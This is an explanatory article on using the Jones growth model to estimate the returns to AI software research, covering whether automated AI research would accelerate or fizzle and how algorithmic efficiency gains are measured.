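# Estimating the returns to AI software research with the Jones model

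## The Jones model and what "returns to research effort" means

The Jones model is an equation from growth economics that relates the amount of research on a technology to how fast the technology improves. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, devised it in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies. Economists have since fitted it to computer chips and crop yields. People who study AI have fitted it to AI software, meaning the training methods, model architectures and code that let a given amount of computing power achieve more.

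Estimates of the returns to research effort are meant to help answer what would happen if AI systems took over the job of improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips do more research, and that research would improve the software again. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. Progress could speed up or fade, depending on which effect is stronger. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", after the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In a foom, a given percentage improvement in the software leads to a larger percentage improvement in what the software's own research then produces, while in a fizzle it leads to a smaller one.

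The returns to research effort, written r, measure this balance. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In the simplest version of the model, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

### The equation

The model is a single line:

(dA/dt) / A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is software efficiency, measured by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance, relative to a base year. If developers can now match a 2020 model with a tenth of the compute, A has risen tenfold since 2020. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, and dividing it by A gives a proportional growth rate, like the growth rate of GDP. E is research effort, which different authors measure by counting researchers, counting papers, or combining people and computing power. The constant θ (theta) adjusts for the units of measurement.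 It affects the speed of progress but not r.

That leaves the two exponents, each of which describes a different kind of diminishing return.

λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the current rate of progress from 1% more research effort, with A held where it is. Economists call a figure of this sort an elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. With λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5 they make it only about 1.4 times as fast. Two teams may hit on the same trick in the same month, or a project may consist of steps that nobody can run side by side, and a lab that doubles its staff in a hurry may have to hire less able people. The literature's name for this is "stepping on toes".

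There is no agreed value for λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set it to 1 in their main analysis for two reasons. They measured research by spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so less able, lower-paid researchers already counted for less. They also expected duplication to be less of a problem when research grows over decades than when someone tries to double it within a year. Other economists had considered a λ above 1, because researchers might make one another more productive. Setting λ to 1 is hardest to defend when research grows suddenly, as it would if an AI company multiplied its research effort within months.

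β (beta) is about what past success does to further progress. Each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve a proportional growth rate that is lower by a factor of 2^β. At β = 0 nothing fades. At β = 1 each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed research staff can sustain, and at β = 3 it cuts that rate to an eighth. The loss from a low λ goes away if the staff shrinks again, since it comes from having many people at work at once. The loss from β stays, because the discoveries stay made.

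Some authors write the equation with φ (phi) instead of β. Multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^φ, with φ = 1 − β

and the two versions are identical. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says that he goes back and forth between them in his own work. The φ version shows something that β hides. When φ is positive (β below 1), past discoveries help researchers to add more to A in absolute terms, even though the percentage gain per researcher shrinks. When φ is negative (β above 1), even the absolute gain shrinks. So β = 0.2 is the same as φ = 0.8, and β = 3 is the same as φ = −2.

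### How β got into the model

The growth models of around 1990 had no β. In Paul Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting the Jones equation, treats Romer's model as the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1. In that case, a constant number of researchers gives constant exponential growth, and a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate.

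Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this "scale effects" prediction was inconsistent with the record of the industrialised economies, where research effort had grown enormously while growth rates had stayed flat or gradually declined. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the record.

Defenders of the older assumption replied that a larger economy might make more kinds of product, so that each kind gets no more researchers than before. National totals would then hide research that was as productive as ever within each product. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this by looking at individual products and firms. It found that research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, was falling sharply in chips, crops and medicine, and in data from company accounts.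 Growth had held up only because research effort kept rising to offset the fall.

Jones's 2022 review sets out the theory that grew from this, called "semi-endogenous growth". Growth is endogenous because people inside the model produce it by doing research. It is only "semi" endogenous because the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the model takes as given and which ultimately depends on population growth. If a country moves a larger share of its workers into research, its technology improves faster for a while and reaches a permanently higher level, but its growth rate drifts back to where it was.

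The AI literature changes one part of this, because software can also do research and its quantity doesn't depend on the birth rate. In their September 2026 work on recursive self-improvement (AI progress that feeds further AI progress), Cunningham and his co-authors start from the Jones equation, with A as algorithmic efficiency, and add a link from the capabilities of AI systems back to research.

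### Getting r from two growth rates

Observing λ or β directly is hard. Most estimates of r get around this with a special case, balanced growth, in which A and E each grow at a constant rate. Write g_A for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_E for that of research effort. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives

ln g_A = ln θ + λ · ln E − β · ln A

Now consider how each term changes over a year. ln E rises by g_E and ln A rises by g_A. The term ln θ does not move, and the left side does not move either, because g_A is constant. So

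0 = λ · g_E − β · g_A

which rearranges to β · g_A = λ · g_E, and then to

r = λ / β = g_A / g_E

On a steady growth path, research effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research, so we can calculate r by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. A lower r means that research effort must grow faster to sustain the same rate of progress.

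The shortcut gives only the ratio r = λ/β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has r = 2, as does a field with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, and the two are indistinguishable on a steady path. If research effort suddenly doubled, the growth rate would immediately double in the first field but rise by only about a third in the second. In both, the extra growth would then fade until A was four times what it would otherwise have been. Those are the two doublings of A that r = 2 predicts for one doubling of research effort.

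Using the simple ratio to estimate r also requires A to grow at a steady rate. If growth in A is slowing, the left side of the logged equation is falling, and the ratio overstates r. If growth is speeding up, the ratio understates r.

How long a technology takes to settle into steady growth depends heavily on β. Jones calculates the half-life, which is the number of years the growth rate takes to close half the gap to its steady value. For a steady rate of 1% a year and a starting rate of 2%, he gets 14 years with β = 3 and 203 years with β = 0.2. The half-life is inversely proportional to the steady rate, so it is much shorter for software, which improves quickly. If the steady rate is one doubling a year and growth again starts at twice the steady rate, the half-life is about seven months with β = 1 and about three years with β = 0.2. Balanced growth is therefore a more plausible assumption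 for AI software than for a national economy, provided that research effort has been growing at a constant rate.

Erdil and colleagues also advise using the law only where exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponential growth in A. A benchmark score that gains a few points every year is therefore unsuitable as A, though an exponential function of the score might work.

### An example with round numbers

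Take an invented field in which software efficiency triples every year and research effort doubles every year. It is tempting to divide 3 by 2 and get 1.5, or to divide a 200% increase by a 100% increase and get 2. Both are wrong. The growth rates in the derivation are continuous ones, so a multiple of "m times per year" has to become ln m first:

- g_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- g_E = ln 2 ≈ 0.69
- r ≈ 1.10 / 0.69 ≈ 1.6

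As a check, 2 raised to the power 1.6 is about 3, so each doubling of effort has gone with 1.6 doublings of efficiency. Totals over a longer period give the same result. After three years, efficiency is up 27-fold and effort 8-fold, and ln 27 / ln 8 is about 1.6.

Now suppose the software record is right, but the first count of inputs covered only researchers and missed the fast growth in the computing power they use for experiments. With that computing power included, research effort has been quadrupling every year, so g_E = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and r ≈ 0.8. The estimate of r has fallen from well above 1 to below it, with no change in the measured software progress.

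An error in the level of research effort does much less harm than an error in its growth rate. A survey that always misses half of the researchers still gives the correct g_E, and therefore the correct r, but one that misses half of them at the start and none at the end gives the wrong value for both.

### What the model gives outside AI

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues report that keeping this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 draft, they measured research effort by adding up the research spending of some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of skilled workers. This measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. Doubling every two years is a continuous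 growth rate of 35% a year (half of ln 2). Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5, which means β ≈ 0.2 if λ = 1.

Research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18, yet the returns to research effort were very high. Both can be true because falling research productivity only shows that β is above zero, while r also depends on how much progress the extra effort produced. Bloom and colleagues make the same point in terms of β. They argue that productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because research effort there grew so fast, even though diminishing returns were milder than in any other case they studied.

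The estimate of r depends heavily on whose research is counted. Depending on how the draft weights each firm's spending, research effort rose between 8-fold, which gives an r of about 7, and 26-fold, which gives about 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.6. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and Erdil and his co-authors warn that in a young field, a narrow measure of inputs can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

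The 2017 draft gives β for several other fields. With λ = 1, r is simply 1/β:

| Field | β | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 |
| US listed firms (four measures of growth) | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Cotton is the exception. One way of counting cotton research gives β = 2.5, and another gives −0.9, which would mean that ideas had been getting easier to find. The row for listed firms is the least reliable because it uses growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as proxies for new ideas, and these all change for many reasons besides research.

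For the US economy, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.35, but this overstates r because productivity growth was not steady and slowed over the period. Bloom and his co-authors account for the slowdown by using the fall in research productivity instead. Their β of 3.4 corresponds to an r of 0.29.

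Writers on AI usually quote a slightly different figure. Epoch AI gives r ≈ 0.32 as the result of the published 2020 study, and a median of about 0.25 from its own replication. Doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25% if r is 0.32, and by about 19% if it is 0.25. This gap is small next to the uncertainty in the data. Total factor productivity is a residual, so it depends on what else the economist includes in the model. Jones, for instance, credits part of its growth since 1950 to a better allocation of workers and resources, such as the decline of discrimination in hiring. That leaves less growth to attribute to ideas and lowers r. He also suspects that official figures undercount research, because they mostly leave out work such as starting a new kind of firm.

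None of these values applies to AI software. They also can't be compared directly with each other, because r depends on the unit used to measure A. If chip makers had counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of on its whole surface, the growth rate would have been half as large and r would have been 2.5 instead of 5, even with the same engineers making the same chips. To ask whether AI research could speed itself up, one needs a unit that matches this feedback. Epoch AI's simplest model uses the number of hours of human-equivalent research that a fixed amount of computing can deliver.

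## Why a return above 1 matters once AI does the research

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and that they run on a fixed stock of computing power, c. If A is the amount of human-equivalent research that one unit of computing can deliver, as in Epoch AI's model, then research effort is the product of the two:

E = c · A

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting c · A for E in the Jones equation gives

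(dA/dt) / A = θ · A^(−β) · (c · A)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

A is now the only quantity on the right-hand side that changes. A higher A slows proportional growth through β and speeds it up through λ, because more researchers are at work. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which leaves three possibilities:

- If λ is smaller than β (r below 1), the growth rate falls as the software improves, and progress fades.
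- If λ equals β (r = 1), the growth rate stays where it is, and A grows exponentially.
- If λ is larger than β (r above 1), every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates.

This is where the threshold at r = 1 comes from. As long as β is positive, λ > β is the same condition as λ/β > 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the threshold by the same substitution in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper by researchers from universities and AI companies. The stock of compute appears only in the multiplier c^λ, so a company with twice the chips improves its software faster at any given level of A, but the extra chips don't affect whether its progress speeds up or fades.

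Growth can speed up here because AI systems do the research. With a fixed human staff, E does not respond to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β) and can rise only if β is negative. Cotton was the only field in the previous section with a negative β, and only on one of two counts. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms don't find a negative β either. In a field with β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% under a fixed human staff. If AI systems take over the research and λ = 1, each doubling raises it by 41%, even though good ideas are running out just as quickly as before.

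But automating research is not enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and his co-authors point out that the explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Automation adds λ to the exponent, but if β is larger than λ, the exponent is still negative.

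### The same result in doubling times

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, contains a toy model that needs no exponents. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work needed for the next doubling triples, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

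Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the previous one. The tipping point is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

The toy model is the Jones model with λ = 1. If the required work triples with each doubling of A, β is about 1.6 and r is about 0.6. If the work instead grows by half with each doubling, β is about 0.6 and r is about 1.7.

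For any λ and β, each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to four invented fields in which the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
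| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | no end date |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | no end date |

Two of these fields have r = 2, and yet they behave quite differently. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the eleventh doubling takes 11 days. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, it takes three months. The reason is visible if one rewrites the exponent in terms of r:

λ − β = λ · (1 − 1/r)

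The bracket is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1, so r determines whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the size of λ − β, which is proportional to λ for a given r. Balanced growth yields only r, so calculating how quickly the doublings would shorten requires a value of λ from another source.

Many calculations set λ to 1. Forethought's graph of progress after automation does this, with a note that it ignores the "stepping on toes" effect. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last with λ = 1, but only 16% longer with λ = 0.5. Setting λ too high therefore exaggerates the acceleration when r is above 1 and the slowdown when r is below 1.

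Progress can also be very fast at the start of a slowdown. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes one month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. In this model, A keeps rising without limit. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, it eventually grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential.

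### Infinity on paper

In the last column of the table, where λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the doublings take 1 year, 0.71 years, 0.5 years, 0.35 years and so on. Infinitely many of these times add up to only 1 / (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years, by which point A has gone to infinity. Mathematicians call this point a singularity, and the curve leading up to it is a hyperbola. If g is today's continuous growth rate, the singularity is 1 / ((λ − β) · g) years away.

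The idea predates the use of the Jones model for AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do the research behind Moore's law and computing speed has just taken two years to double. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. Computing speed becomes infinite four years after the start of the first doubling. In the Jones model, this example has λ = 1 and β = 0. Real chip research does face diminishing returns, but in theory they would add little time. With β = 0.2, the value for chip density in the previous section, the four years become 4.7.

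Nobody should take the infinity literally, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field does. In the 3.4-year case, for example, the 21st doubling would take under nine hours and the 41st 30 seconds. In those 30 seconds, AI systems would have to find, test and deploy an improvement that doubles the software's efficiency.

Ord calls the time one trip around this loop takes the generation time. The Jones equation has no such quantity, because it treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. If each trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite at every date, however large the gain per trip. A true singularity would need the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this very unlikely,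 but he considers it plausible that growth would climb from its present rate to a much faster exponential rate set by the speed of the machines, continue at that rate for a while, and then level off.

The singularity also depends on the assumption that the growth rate is a power of A. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A instead, progress would accelerate forever, but A would not become infinite in a finite time. Accelerating growth therefore doesn't always lead to a singularity, although it does in the Jones model with AI researchers.

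There is also a limit to how much any software can do with a given stock of chips. Chan and colleagues note that r has to fall below 1 as software approaches this limit, and Forethought adds that r would be zero at the limit, because more research could achieve nothing further. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above the first AI systems that can automate AI research. It argues that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. This is a reason to think there is room for improvement, but it doesn't show how quickly r would fall along the way.

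An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates until something outside the model limits it. Ord defends such models by arguing that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still cover a very large range of capabilities, because progress is so fast during that time.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalize the threshold. They draw AI development as a diagram in which an arrow connects each quantity to whatever it helps to produce, and they assign an elasticity to every arrow. A feedback loop is a path that starts at A and leads back to dA/dt, the speed at which A improves. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along the path. For example, if a 1% rise in A improves AI capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in capabilities speeds up software progress by 0.6%, the loop's strength is 0.3.

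If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%. The proportional growth rate of A therefore rises, and progress accelerates.

In the Jones model with human researchers there is only one loop, from A directly to dA/dt, with a strength of 1 − β (Jones's φ). The sum exceeds 1 only if β is negative. AI researchers add a second loop. A 1% rise in A increases research effort by 1%, which increases dA/dt by λ%, so the loop has a strength of λ. The condition becomes

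(1 − β) + λ > 1

which simplifies to λ > β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5 the sum is 1.5, and with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 it is 0.5.

This sum is also the source of a confusing clash of notation. Ord writes the model as dA/dt = k · A^r, so his r is the exponent 1 + λ − β and not the ratio λ/β. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, which makes the mistake easy to miss, but they usually differ everywhere else:

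| λ | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β (Ord's r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two agree in the last row because β is 1. Ord's r determines how quickly the doublings shorten, since each takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, but dividing two growth rates doesn't give r. Other letters change meaning too. Cunningham and colleagues write R for research effort and E for experimental compute, which is only one part of that effort.

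### What the threshold takes for granted

The derivation assumes that AI systems do all the research. If they can improve only some parts of the software, the other parts may limit overall progress. Cunningham and his co-authors consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Suppose the two use equal amounts of compute today, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no compute, the total falls by no more than half, so A can at most double. There may be a burst of rapid progress, which Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt, but it ends unless AI systems start to improve the other process too.

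A further assumption is that research effort rises in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition in a way that makes this explicit:

r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities) × (elasticity of AI capabilities to A) > 1

The threshold is r = 1 only if the two elasticities multiply to 1. If doubling A made research effort only 1.5 times as large, their product would be about 0.58 and r would have to exceed 1.7. If doubling A more than doubled research effort, an r somewhat below 1 would be enough. It is natural to assume that research effort is proportional to A when A measures how efficiently a company can run its AI systems. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable when A measures how efficiently the company can train them, because the company then gains smarter systems instead of more of them.

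The exponents also have to stay constant while research effort grows enormously. As Chan and colleagues point out, economists have checked such models against growth rates of a few per cent a year, and growth in an explosion would be far faster. A constant λ implies that adding researchers always speeds up progress, even when millions are already at work, but some problems have to be solved one step after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit to the model on how far researchers can work in parallel. With that limit, historical growth rates alone are no longer enough to determine whether the feedback loop explodes.

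Finally, the equation E = c · A omits other necessary inputs, such as computing power for experiments. If software progress does little to reduce the need for computing power, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### If the stock of compute grows

Holding compute fixed works in the opposite direction. Epoch AI describes it as a conservative assumption, because AI companies keep buying chips. Suppose that c grows at a constant rate g_c. When r is below 1, progress no longer fades to nothing. It settles at the rate where the growing supply of AI researchers just offsets the rising difficulty of research, and the method used for balanced growth in the previous section gives that rate:

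g_A = g_c · r / (1 − r)

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5, and on fixed compute each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If compute doubles every year, A eventually doubles every year too. With r = 0.8, it would eventually double four times a year. This steady rate grows without limit as r approaches 1. At r = 1 there is no steady rate, because any continuing growth in compute makes progress accelerate.

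So far compute has grown for reasons outside the model. If AI systems also earn the money that pays for new chips, they create more feedback loops. Better AI raises output (a company's revenue or a country's GDP), and part of that output buys more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this case in which the software loop contributes r when research effort is proportional to A, and the loops through the economy add their own strengths. The total still has to exceed 1, but r can be below 1. With r = 0.8, progress would accelerate if the economic loops contributed more than 0.2. The calculation assumes that investment in compute and data rises in step with output.

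*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the general theory, modeling an economy with several research sectors that feed into one another. In their simulation, fully automating software research produces a singularity within six years if AI also automates just 5% of the work in other sectors. Feedback through the wider economy is slower than feedback within software, because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

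## How AI software progress is measured

Every estimate of r needs g_A, the growth rate of software efficiency (A), which researchers cannot observe directly. They can observe a model's performance, its release date, and roughly how much compute its developer used to train it. They work out how much of the improvement over time the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare A to total factor productivity, which is also a residual. A therefore includes the effect of any input that researchers fail to count.

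Researchers usually assume that capability depends on effective compute, which is the product A · T. Here T is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (the elementary calculations that chips perform).

### A scaling law with a date in it

The standard historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected language models published between 2012 and 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text, and 231 of them came with enough information to use. Their measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. In simplified form:

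loss = a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. To bring in software progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow every year even if the real ones stay put:

N_eff = N · e^(n·t) and D_eff = D · e^(d·t)

Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so better software alone makes effective compute grow at the rate g_A = n + d.

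"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates in its preferred fit that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Later authors usually round the gain to 3×.

The main difficulty is separating the effects of better software and more computing power, because developers introduced better methods and bigger training runs at the same time. The data contain few cases of old software on huge computers or new software on tiny ones. The fit also assumes that every developer has the same software at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, calls that assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the resulting error could go in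 either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reach it with less compute, and draw a line through them. This requires no theory of how compute and date combine, but usually only a handful of models are available. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, per year.

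### Training efficiency is not running efficiency

Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to produce a model of a given capability. Inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run the model, and sample efficiency concerns the amount of data it needs to learn from. Nearly all published growth rates are for training efficiency.

The feedback loop in the previous section, E = c · A, depends on inference efficiency, but training a model with less compute doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. The compute needed to run a conventional model depends on N but not on D, so only the n part of g_A improves inference efficiency. If n and d were equal, a 3× gain in training efficiency would include only a 1.7× gain in inference efficiency for an equally capable model.

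The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues suggests that the split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency is far from equal. They attributed about 17% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, 2% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to more compute and data. But Ho's essay calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result.

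Inference also improves in ways that don't show up in the training figures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give training efficiency and inference efficiency separate equations. Better training efficiency produces more capable AI systems, which improve both kinds of efficiency. Better inference efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, who also improve both. The inference loop adds to the training loop, so progress could accelerate even if the training loop were too weak to cause acceleration alone. Anyone who puts a measured growth rate for training efficiency into E = c · A is assuming that inference efficiency has grown equally fast.

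### From 1.6× to 20× a year

The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length. In later estimates, researchers try to cover more of the training process by measuring what finished models can do.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half of the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. To find out how much of this compute explains, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers used essentially the same algorithms at several sizes. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rises with compute along a roughly straight line.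 If γ (gamma) is its slope, then

growth rate of horizon = γ · (g_T + g_A)

where g_T is the growth rate of training compute. Solving for g_A, they get about 3.5× a year. The answer depends heavily on the slope. Suppose that compute grows 4.1× a year. With a seven-month doubling time, a slope of 0.5 gives software progress of 2.6× a year, and a slope of 0.4 gives 4.8×. Two model families aren't much to base a slope on, and the line levels off somewhat at the top.

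*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks because models soon outgrow any single one. Its statistical model gives each of 179 AI models a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. This puts models that never took the same test on one scale. Ho's essay lists three rates of software progress from this project, which differ only because of the method used: 6× a year from the main fit, 10× from direct comparisons between models, and 20× from a different regression.

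The essay also lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, who drew lines through models of similar capability. His median is 16× a year and his overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he says this guess could easily change.

Two groups have trained models themselves instead of comparing published ones, and both found slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1× a year for the largest training runs and much less for small ones. Patel and Han (2026), in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate 1.57×.

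| Estimate | Gain per year | g_A | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.10 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time trend |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.25 | Finished models, 2019–2025 | Time horizon against compute |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6×, 10× or 20× | 1.8, 2.3 or 3.0 | Finished models | Combined benchmarks |
| Scher | 16× to 20× | 2.8 to 3.0 | Finished models | Compute needed for a fixed capability |
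| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | 10× | 2.3 | All of training | Judgement |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 0.74 | Pretraining at frontier scale, 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 0.45 | Pretraining at small scale, 2019–2025 | Small experiments |

These studies of finished models cannot fully account for post-training. A finished model's performance includes whatever post-training added, but developers publish little about how much compute post-training took. Ho therefore classes the estimates by Whitfill, Scher and his own 2025 group as mostly about pretraining, while Cunningham and colleagues list the 3.5× estimate as covering the entire stack.

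The choice of rate greatly affects r. If the measure of research effort stays the same, replacing 3× with 10× multiplies an estimate of r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, which is less than the 3.3-fold ratio between the two rates. Ho's essay overstates the effect as a several-fold increase.

### Catching up is easier than leading

Some of the high rates measure how little compute developers need to reach a level of capability that somebody else has already reached. They can do this by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the reduction looks like a 30-fold gain in software efficiency.

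A company at the frontier has no larger model to copy. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation reduces the compute needed to match today's best model, but it doesn't give anyone a way to train a better one with 10^25 operations. An intelligence explosion would need better models from the same compute, so a catch-up rate isn't the right g_A for it. Distillation can't explain all of the high estimates, though, because researchers still found very fast progress in some studies after trying to exclude distilled models.

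Catch-up can also be slower. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5× a year, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

### Algorithms that only help large models

The 3× rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible for it. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components each saved less than half of the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from older LSTM networks to transformers, gave a gain of only 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better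 ways of splitting text into units and "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) brings the total to about 76×. Over eleven years that is 1.5× a year, the rate that Cunningham and his co-authors quote for small models.

Gundlach and his co-authors then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to about 30 million parameters. The transformers' advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder one. By extrapolation, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth 352× at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. A later correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text was worth another 3.7×. These two changes make up 88% of the 3,360× total on a logarithmic scale. The small components did not change scaling in the same way, since a transformer without four of the improvements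 made since 2017 scaled almost exactly like a modern one.

Authors quote different frontier rates from this work because its figures have changed between versions and depend on the compute level. Cunningham and colleagues quote 2.5× a year, Ho's essay gives 2.23×, and the current version of the paper gives 2.1×.

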